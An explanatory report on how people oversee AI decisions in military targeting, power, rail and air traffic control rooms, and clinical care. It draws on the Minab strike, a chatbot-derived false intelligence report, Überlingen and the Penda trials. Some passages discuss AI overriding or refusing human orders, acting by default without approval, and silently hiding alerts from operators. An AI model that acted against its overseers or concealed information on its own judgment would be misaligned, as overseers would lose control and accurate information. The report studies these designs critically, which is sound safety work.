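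Outdated information is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. Bloomberg reported that US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, although it was operating as a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells Bloomberg's reporting and lists outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI among the causes officials described. Its headline overstates the officials' account, because the Pentagon has published no finding that blames AI.

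Maven's role is much less certain. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Pentagon officials reply that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

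Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

A person may have approved the strike, and the software may have worked as intended, without anyone checking whether the building was still a military one. If both the reviewer and the software relied on one old database entry, the review would have added almost nothing. Investigators would need to find out what the reviewer saw, how long they had and whether any of the evidence came from outside that database.

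### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of false intelligence. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out what they described:

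1. An analyst at a US special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
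4. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but it is unclear how China would have responded. The Pentagon gave CNN no comment. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a later request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

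The chatbot had no authority over anyone, and its first error might have gone no further than the analyst. The second use of AI may have been more dangerous because it put a guess in the familiar format of a checked report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data are. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data come from.

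Human review stopped the boarding, but only once aircraft were in the air. Comparing the claim with the manifest before the report circulated would have been safer. The episode is weak evidence of how often such reviews succeed, because an error that nobody catches may never become known. Schuler adds that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

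### Experiments on military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

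People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer too trusting, but the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it cannot establish the effect of training. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

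In trials that began in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has tested trained operators on simulated battle problems, such as matching weapons to targets, with and without AI software. The Air Force reported that software in one trial made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. In another set of results, 97 per cent of the best software's options were workable, compared with 48 per cent of people's options, which typically took about 19 minutes to produce. Major General Robert Claude had cautioned in September 2025 that the software produced more plans, and produced them faster, but that they were not always workable.

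These results strongly support using software to generate options. They are much weaker evidence about human review, because they measure the speed and quality of the proposals, not whether operators noticed the bad ones. If 3 per cent of options are unworkable, a list of 300 contains about nine. A workable option may still be unlawful. To test human review, the Air Force would have to plant errors in the software's recommendations and vary how long operators had to find them.

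There is little evidence from real strikes. The US introduced Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm there. The harm increased, but the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so it's impossible to tell how much of the increase the software caused.

### Software that checks people's targeting

Militaries could use the same technology to question targets as well as to find them. People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by the overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis warned that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copies current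 practice, and said militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent it.

After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has stricter procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who rejects a target because of a wrong entry must get someone to correct the entry, or the same site could come up as a target again.

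Scholz and Galliott (2018), in *AI in Weapons*, propose putting a check in the weapon itself. Their "minimally-just AI" would recognise protected places and symbols, such as the red cross, and would not attack them even if a person ordered it to. This would count as a block on the scale of authority. It could prevent an attack but never start one, so its errors would lead to missed targets rather than unintended deaths from a new strike.

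Each kind of check has its own blind spots.

| The software compares the target with | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A list of protected sites | A strike too close to a listed school or hospital | A school that nobody has listed, or wrong coordinates |
| A limit on the age of the data | A building that nobody has checked for years | A recent report that repeats an old conclusion |
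| Other sources, such as public maps | A "barracks" with a playground and a school website | An error that every source copied, or false information planted by an enemy |
| Rules based on the law of war | A missing legal review, or an expected death toll above the commander's limit | A wrong estimate of the death toll, or harm that is excessive for the military gain |

People do not agree on when civilian harm is excessive. A program can therefore require a commander to make and record that judgement, but it should not approve a strike just because the form is complete.

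A machine check can direct limited review time to the targets most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets proposed in a day are wrong. A check that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag 65 targets, of which 16 are wrong. Having two people spend an hour on each flagged target would take 130 working hours, or between five and six people on duty around the clock. Having two people spend half an hour on every proposed target would take 42.

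Four wrong targets would still get through, and reviewers might look less carefully at the 935 targets that the check did not flag. The result also depends on where the check gets its data. If half of the 20 errors came from a database that the check also used, and the check missed all of those, 12 wrong targets would get through instead of four.

For a fixed building, the check should be able to hold the strike until a second person confirms the target, because the building will usually still be there the next day and nobody can undo a strike. But if a missile launcher is about to fire, people could die during a delay, and there may be time only for an alert. A person should be able to release the hold in either case. Otherwise an enemy could protect a base by painting a red cross on it or filling the internet with claims that it is a school.

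### Supervisors, teammates and handlers

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) uses the US Patriot air-defence system to illustrate the limits of the usual arrangement of having a person supervise the machine. Patriot has a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting targets that do not exist. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that its operators commonly lost track of what was in the air, that training standards were missing and that the procedures for autonomous operation were unclear.

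Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which operators with little to do lose skill and attention, so they intervene badly when they have to. Their organisation may then see people as the weak point and automate more of the work. Supervision also fixes the division of tasks in advance, even though conditions change. It leads people to trust a system too much after a long run of good results, and it tends to focus more on whether the system works than on whether its actions are lawful.

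They argue that control should instead come from people and AI working together. This matters most for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, because users steer them with frequent written instructions and developers keep updating them. A person who takes part throughout should understand the situation better than one who waits for an alarm.

Teaming would not have prevented the error about the Chinese ship, however. The analyst was already working with the chatbot and used it to write the report. The process lacked an early check by someone who had not taken part. Close collaboration may help people understand a system, but it can also make them less able to see a mistake they helped to make.

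Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests a different relationship, modelled on how people work with trained animals. In areas such as medicine and war, people would at first treat an autonomous system whose reasoning they cannot inspect somewhat like a dog, and see themselves as its handlers rather than its users. Wood argues that this makes clear who is responsible for what the system does. Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways, and offers the comparison as a starting point from which people could come to see the systems as collaborators.

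Wood also draws on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish trust in performance (that a system is reliable and capable) from moral trust (that it is sincere and ethical). If a test counted only hits, a system that dependably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores the civilians around them would score higher than one that strikes less dependably because it holds back when civilians are near. A test of a targeting system should therefore measure restraint separately from accuracy. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission, since a drone that suits an army fighting another army may be useless to peacekeepers.

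The handler model is most persuasive as an argument for training. Nobody learns to handle dogs from a list of rules, and an officer likewise needs practice with a system's failures as well as its successes. The model fits Maven less well, partly because a software update can change a system overnight, much faster than a dog's habits change. A handler can also watch one dog work, but no one can closely watch a system that proposes a target every 86 seconds. Even a well-trained officer needs enough time and enough colleagues to review those targets.

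### What US and UK policy requires

US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. It also requires realistic testing and operator training, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

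It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends a target for people to attack with an ordinary missile falls largely outside it, even if the software influences the choice of target more than anything in the missile does. The Pentagon's separate AI principles apply more widely. They require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement, but they set no minimum time for reviewing a target.

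The UK's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a more detailed directive issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including software that only advises. It requires teams to assess ethical risks and obtain approval at a level that matches the risk. JSP 936 closes part of the gap in the US directive, but the UK policy's "context-appropriate" standard is no easier to measure than the US directive's "appropriate" one.

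Both countries have good reason to avoid a single rule for every weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot spend half an hour on each target, while a planner choosing buildings for next week can. But a commander could set a minimum review time for each type of target and publish the method without revealing the targets. Without a minimum, a ten-second approval and a two-hour investigation can both count as human judgement. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

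Another gap, Hudson points out, is that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete halt during a war could help the enemy. A narrower pause would carry less risk and still protect people from a repeat of the same error. After Minab, for example, it could have covered only fixed targets whose military status was based on old database entries, until analysts rechecked them.

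### Requirements

1. Before an operation, the command must set a minimum review time for each type of target and calculate how many reviewers the planned peak rate needs. If too few are on duty, the system must hold new targets until a reviewer is free. In exercises at that rate, testers must plant at least 59 wrong targets, including some from AI-written intelligence reports, among sound ones in a realistic proportion. The reviewers must stop every wrong target before the last time to decide and approve at least 90 per cent of the sound ones, so that they cannot pass by rejecting everything. Stopping all 59 puts the rate of missed errors below about 5 per cent at the 95 per cent level.
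2. Any software that checks targets must use at least one source that does not draw on the target database. Testers must mislabel at least 299 protected sites as military in a copy of that database, leaving evidence of their real use in other sources. The software must hold every one and show the conflicting evidence and its date. Only a person who did not propose the target may release a hold. Passing puts the failure rate for this kind of error below about 1 per cent at the same level.

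## Sharing decisions in power, rail and air traffic control rooms

Control room decisions can't wait, even when staff are overloaded, because nobody can pause a power network or an aircraft in flight. Operators have also worked for decades with automatic systems that override their decisions.

### Machines that operators already obey

Automatic train protection compares a train's speed with the distance left before it must stop. At speed v, with brakes that slow the train at a steady rate a, the distance needed is

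d = v² / 2a

A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and slowing by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1,410 metres to stop. If the driver brakes too late, the system applies the brakes, and the driver cannot release them while the train is going too fast.

A nuclear reactor's protection system stops the chain reaction when a measurement such as pressure or coolant flow passes a fixed limit. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in even if the power fails. The system usually needs several independent channels to agree. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 per cent chance of missing a danger, and two must detect it to cause a shutdown. The chance that at least two miss it is

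3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent

If each channel also has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of a needless shutdown, by the same calculation, is 0.03 per cent.

Operators accept these machines because they act on simple conditions, engineers have verified their logic, and there is a safe state to fall back on, such as a stationary train. A learned model doesn't act on simple conditions, and its logic hasn't been verified. Letting three copies of it vote would add little, because they would make the same mistakes.

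A power grid, unlike some other networks, often has no safe state. Suppose three identical lines share a load and each carries 80 per cent of its limit. If protective equipment disconnects one, the other two must carry 120 per cent each, and they may be disconnected too. The grid can withstand the loss of any one line only if each normally carries no more than two-thirds of its limit. Even a reactor shutdown is only partly safe. At Fukushima in 2011 the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel still gave off heat, and the tsunami disabled the cooling.

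People can also override an automatic system that is working correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. Operators cut back the flow because a misleading water-level reading made them think there was too much water, and part of the core melted.

Railways can use a learned model without giving it control over safety. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that signalling is independent of the people and AI systems that reschedule trains. A bad plan can cause hours of delay, but the signals should still keep the trains apart.

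### The operators' work and the planned AI roles

The paper by Mussi and colleagues brings together researchers and five network operators: the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service. It sets out plans and research problems but does not report an experiment.

| Control room | What operators decide now | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
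| Power | How to relieve an overloaded line, by switching connections, changing generation, limiting consumption or using batteries | Recommend remedies and learn from operators' responses |
| Rail | How to change trains' speeds, routes or platforms after a disruption | Anything from checking an operator's plan to rescheduling trains itself |
| Air traffic | When to split a block of airspace between more controllers, or merge blocks | Predict when a change is needed, then recommend it or carry it out |

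Grid engineers mostly work out remedies by hand and test them in a simulation. They have to prepare for the loss of a line as well as for the current load, and they weigh the damage an event would do against its probability. Air traffic supervisors must gather information from several separate systems before they change airspace sectors.

Mussi and colleagues describe two ways to divide railway work between people and AI. Under full automation, the AI detects a problem, chooses a new schedule and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay that triggers a change. Because they review overall results, supervisors may never look at a particular bad decision. Under joint decision-making, the operator and the AI both propose schedules and examine each other's. The AI comes closest to overseeing the operator when it validates the operator's plan.

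An AI that checks operators' decisions needs the right measure of a good plan. Suppose an operator wants to hold a train for four minutes so that 200 passengers can make a connection that runs once an hour. The AI calculates that this would delay six later trains by three minutes each. If it counts only train delays, holding the train adds 22 minutes and not holding it adds none, so the AI objects. But with 150 passengers on the held train and 300 on each of the others, holding it adds 6,000 passenger-minutes of delay and saves the connecting passengers 12,000. The operator is right, and a more accurate forecast of the delays would not have changed the AI's objection.

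Mussi and colleagues suggest keeping people active by making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI agents.

They also propose using physiological signals to estimate an operator's stress and adapt the information on display, without the operator consciously noticing. This is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust, because an operator who doesn't know that the system has hidden some alerts may see few alerts and assume the network is running normally. The system should show when it has simplified the display and let the operator restore the hidden information.

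### The last time to decide

Mussi and colleagues calculate the last time to decide by subtracting the time an action takes from the deadline. Suppose an overloaded line is heating up and will disconnect in 20 minutes. If the remedy takes 6 minutes, someone must choose it by minute 14. If the system analyses the problem for 4 minutes before raising an alarm, and the operator then needs 8 minutes to grasp the situation, only 2 minutes remain for the choice:

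20 − 6 − 4 − 8 = 2

Raising the alarm at once would help more than a slightly faster analysis. The operator could study the situation while the analysis ran, be ready by minute 8 and have 6 minutes left. If the forecast is uncertain and the line might disconnect 3 minutes early, the operator has to decide by minute 11, which is a minute before they understand the problem in the original example.

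Each remedy has its own last time to decide, as these invented figures show.

| Remedy | Time it takes | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Switch connections at a substation | 1 minute | Minute 19 |
| Change the output of a running power station | 6 minutes | Minute 14 |
| Start a reserve generator | 15 minutes | Minute 5 |

By the time the operator understands the problem, it is too late for the reserve generator to help. The system could instead ask straight away for permission to start it, since stopping it again would cost little. It should also show when each option expires, because an operator who sees only the cost of each option could spend time on one that is no longer possible.

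### When the time runs out

Designers have to choose what happens if nobody has decided by minute 14. Under "management by consent", one of the arrangements Mussi and colleagues describe for air traffic, the AI acts only with a person's approval, so it does nothing if nobody responds. The alternative is for the AI to act unless someone objects.

Doing nothing is a sensible default when the network can wait safely. In the grid example it lets the line disconnect. Let H be the harm from doing nothing, s the chance that the remedy prevents it, c the remedy's ordinary cost, w the chance that it makes things worse and W the harm it then does. Acting by default is better if

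s × H > c + w × W

With H = 100, s = 0.9, c = 5, w = 0.02 and W = 1,000, the benefit is 90 and the cost is 25. If w is 0.1, the cost rises to 105 and doing nothing is better. A grid company may struggle to tell whether w is 0.02 or 0.1, because harmful failures are rare. The default should therefore come from a short list of reversible remedies that engineers have already simulated. If none fits, the existing protection should act as it does today.

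The organisation should also count how often the default takes effect. If operators run out of time in 60 per cent of cases, the AI is making most of the decisions, even if its official role is to recommend.

### How air traffic controllers judge colleagues and tools

Air traffic controllers already decide many times a shift how far to trust a machine. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. The work is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage aircraft.

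One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was "spot on" 90 per cent of the time and knew where to be careful with it. Both figures are personal impressions, not measured error rates. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that trust has "contours", meaning controllers trust the same tool more in some situations than in others. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has good resolution.

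Controllers learn how their tools behave partly by swapping tips with colleagues on their "watch", the group that shares their shifts. An overseeing AI that rarely intervened would give a watch much less to discuss than a conflict detector that raises alerts all day. Watches also differ in how they use the same equipment, so an AI trained on one watch's decisions might treat another's normal practice as an error.

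*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a short symposium paper, describes how controllers' trust in people, institutions and tools is connected. With a colleague they know well, controllers take more shortcuts and leave more unsaid, which can save time and fuel. With a newcomer, they are more formal and state their intentions. They can work with someone they don't know because they trust the training and the validation, which a controller must pass for each sector.

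Controllers are trained never to rely on tools alone. When in doubt, they compare one tool with another or draw on what they know about how the tools work. They also keep track of how busy their colleagues are and adjust their own work accordingly.

An AI agent could start like a newly validated colleague, making explicit proposals and gaining approval for one sector at a time, and be validated again after an update. It would need to hold back minor suggestions when the controller was busy. The 2026 paper covers two roles for an agent: controlling a sector while a person supervises, and recommending actions to a person who is in control. In both, the person judges the agent, so the study is only indirect evidence about an agent that judges the person.

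Controllers could also lose their qualification by supervising. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay validated. If someone who now does 100 hours handed 90 per cent of them to an agent, only 10 would remain.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

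Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two units co-ordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS told the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but a controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev to descend. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* recounts that both aircraft descended, because the 757 crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller without telling Zurich about the TCAS order to climb.

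The crews did not share a clear rule about which order took priority. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US rules required pilots to follow TCAS, but those of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, did not address the question. But DW quoted a project manager at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, as saying that ICAO had sent all states guidance in 1997 telling pilots to follow TCAS. A Russian transport official replied that European training rules set no priority and left the decision to the captain.

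The investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to its instructions. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over the controller, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The rule has narrow exceptions, such as when obeying TCAS would fly the aircraft into the ground.

This rule takes the final decision away from people, and the case for it is unusually strong. Crews have only seconds to act, and TCAS protects both aircraft only if both crews follow it. If one crew overrides it, the other crew's correct response can lead to a collision. A learned system that advises controllers has not been shown to warrant the same priority. If an AI agent controlled a sector, pilots should treat its instructions like a human controller's and still put TCAS first.

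The investigators also wanted aircraft to send TCAS orders to the controller automatically, FlightGlobal reports. With a priority rule, the pilot knows which order to follow, but the controller still needs to know that the pilot is following it. Power grids have a similar problem across borders. If two neighbouring companies each use an AI to reduce the load on their own lines, each may push power onto the other's lines. The companies need to agree in advance whose action comes first, and each needs to see what the other's system has ordered.

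### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, sorts AI into four levels by the role left to the person. Its 2024 concept paper subdivides the upper three.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1: assistance | Improves the person's information (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Makes every decision and carries it out |
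| 2: teaming | Can choose and carry out actions, to support the person's goal (2A) or a shared goal (2B) | Oversees the AI and can override it at any time |
| 3: advanced automation | Has full authority to decide and act | Safeguards it remotely (3A) or is not involved (3B) |

These levels measure how much of the work the AI does, not its power over a person's decision. A system that refused a controller's instruction and allowed no override would be hard to place, because it would have too much authority for Level 2 even if it did no other work.

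The 2024 paper also lists what EASA expects a Level 2B system to do. The system should build its own representation of the situation, share it with the user, and ask for a cross-check when procedures require one. It should identify when the user's strategy could be better, give reasons for an alternative, and accept a refusal. In an abnormal situation, it should diagnose the problem and explain the likely consequences. It should also be able to change who does which task.

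One objective is that, in a time-critical situation, the system should detect poor decisions by the user, and alert and help the user early enough for them to act. EASA says that a decision can be judged only on the information the person had, and that a single imperfect decision often does no harm because later ones can correct it. Both are reasons not to alert a controller to every imperfect decision.

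However, the objective sets no limit on misses or false alarms. EASA also suggests detecting hurried decisions from stress in a controller's voice, but a controller may sound stressed while handling an emergency well.

The paper is non-binding guidance that limits where learned systems can be used. EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only outside the most safety-critical functions, which would exclude any learned system whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe.

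The framework is still changing. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI under the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that these cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would apply them to each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that extends the concept paper to Level 3, with comments due by 12 August. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, an independent system could replace the person who monitors a Level 3 AI.

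In its September statement, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and told regulators to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also said that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company could use that exemption to avoid testing a tool whose output staff approve without checking it properly, so regulators should ask for evidence of how many planted errors the staff catch.

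### Simulators, prototypes and live control rooms

The AI roles planned for grids, railways and airspace sectors are based on simulations and a prototype. Developers can test software in open-source simulators, using Grid2Op for power, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for air traffic. The prototype's four panels show the network, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In one example, it warns that a power line is at 112 per cent of its limit and suggests switching connections at a substation or reducing a generator's output by 3 megawatts.

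Mussi and colleagues report no results from operators using these systems on a live network, and write that evidence on how transparency affects people's workload and response times is limited. The UK studies observed live control rooms, but the controllers were using existing tools. Researchers can use a simulator to show that an AI finds a good remedy within 4 minutes, but measuring the 8 minutes an operator needs to understand it requires real operators.

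### Requirements

1. As soon as the system predicts a deadline, it must show the last time to decide for each option and what will happen by default. At least 59 typical operators should each face an unfamiliar problem in a simulator at peak workload. Every one must correctly explain the problem and choose an option before the last time to decide. In at least 299 further runs, testers must let the time run out. The default must take effect before the deadline and keep the network within its limits every time. Passing puts the failure rate below about 5 per cent for operators and 1 per cent for the default, at the 95 per cent level.
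2. Every organisation whose staff or systems can give orders in the same situation must adopt one written order of priority. In at least 59 joint exercises, each with a different team, testers must make the AI, a person and the existing protection give conflicting orders without notice. Every team must follow the order with the highest priority, and everyone affected must see which order that is before the last time to decide. Testers must also send at least 299 unsafe commands from the AI, and protection that does not depend on the AI must stop them all. Passing puts the failure rates below about 5 and 1 per cent at the same level.

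## Testing the person and the system together

A developer can measure how often an overseeing system is right without involving anyone it will oversee. Whether the system improves decisions also depends on how people respond to it, so testers have to study the people and the system together.

### One model, three results

Take the earlier system that reviews 1,000 decisions, catches 45 of 50 harmful errors and wrongly flags 95 sound decisions. As before, a is the chance that a person acts on a correct alert, and d the chance that a false alert makes them give up a sound decision. If giving up a sound decision also counts as an error, then

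errors that remain = 50 − 45a + 95d

The table applies this to three groups of people using the same system.

| How people respond | a | d | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore most alerts | 0.20 | 0 | 41 |
| They act on most correct alerts and few false ones | 0.80 | 0.05 | 19 |
| They obey most alerts | 0.95 | 0.50 | 55 |

The last group makes more errors than it would without the system. A test of the model alone would give the same result for all three.

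An overall acceptance rate can hide the difference too. If people accept half of the correct alerts and half of the false ones, they accept 70 of the 140 alerts and 75 errors remain. If they accept all 45 correct alerts and 25 false ones, they also accept 70, but only 30 errors remain. Testers therefore need to measure reliance separately when the system is right and when it is wrong. They also need to measure outcomes, the time people take, and how all of these change with use.

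### The 2025 study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

The main results come from March and April, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had the tool, with 95 per cent intervals.

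| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. The language model was GPT-4o throughout, but by then Penda had made the software faster and started coaching clinicians to act on red warnings. The effect on diagnosis and treatment was larger than in the earlier period, which fits the idea that people's response to the tool matters as much as the model. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of practice.

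The share of visits whose first review was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinicians also learned from the tool. They may have been making fewer mistakes, or learned to write notes that the model was less likely to rate red. Independent ratings of the first drafts could distinguish the two.

The benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered.

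OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the notes. The researchers also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes. Its ratings showed 22 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13 per cent fewer in the physicians' ratings. An AI judge may rate notes more highly when a similar model helped to shape them, so a safety test should not depend on AI ratings.

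### The 2026 randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the true effect could be a large reduction, no change or a slight increase.

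The notes improved more clearly. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. For each, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure and started treating it.

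The tool did not slow clinicians much. It cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

### How the crude and adjusted figures can disagree

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different risks, as in this invented example.

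| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 112 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with the tool, because a larger share of the patients whose clinicians had it went to the high-risk clinic.

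The real trial was uneven in this way. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Kawangware, 24 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 329 saw one with it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a plausible cause, and differences between individual clinicians could also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it has weaknesses. There were only 196 treatment failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to estimate any one clinician's usual failure rate well. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. With only about 100 failures in each group, the result could change if treatment had failed for many of the missing patients.

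The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. This is sensible when individual clinics have few failures.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent would take about 52,000 patients, by a standard calculation that uses the trial's allowance for similar results among one clinician's patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Few hospitals could run such a trial before buying a system, so they also need to measure the steps between an alert and a patient's recovery.

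### What 1,000 red alerts reveal about reliance

The trial measured one of those steps directly. Its expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rated the advice and judged how closely the clinician had followed it. The paper's flow diagram gives these counts.

| Rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
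| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 15 of these, partly in 487 and not at all in 214. Only 67 of the alerts that clinicians did not fully follow had neutral or poor advice. At least 634 of the 716 (487 + 214 − 67) were therefore failures to follow good advice fully, so the main problem was under-reliance.

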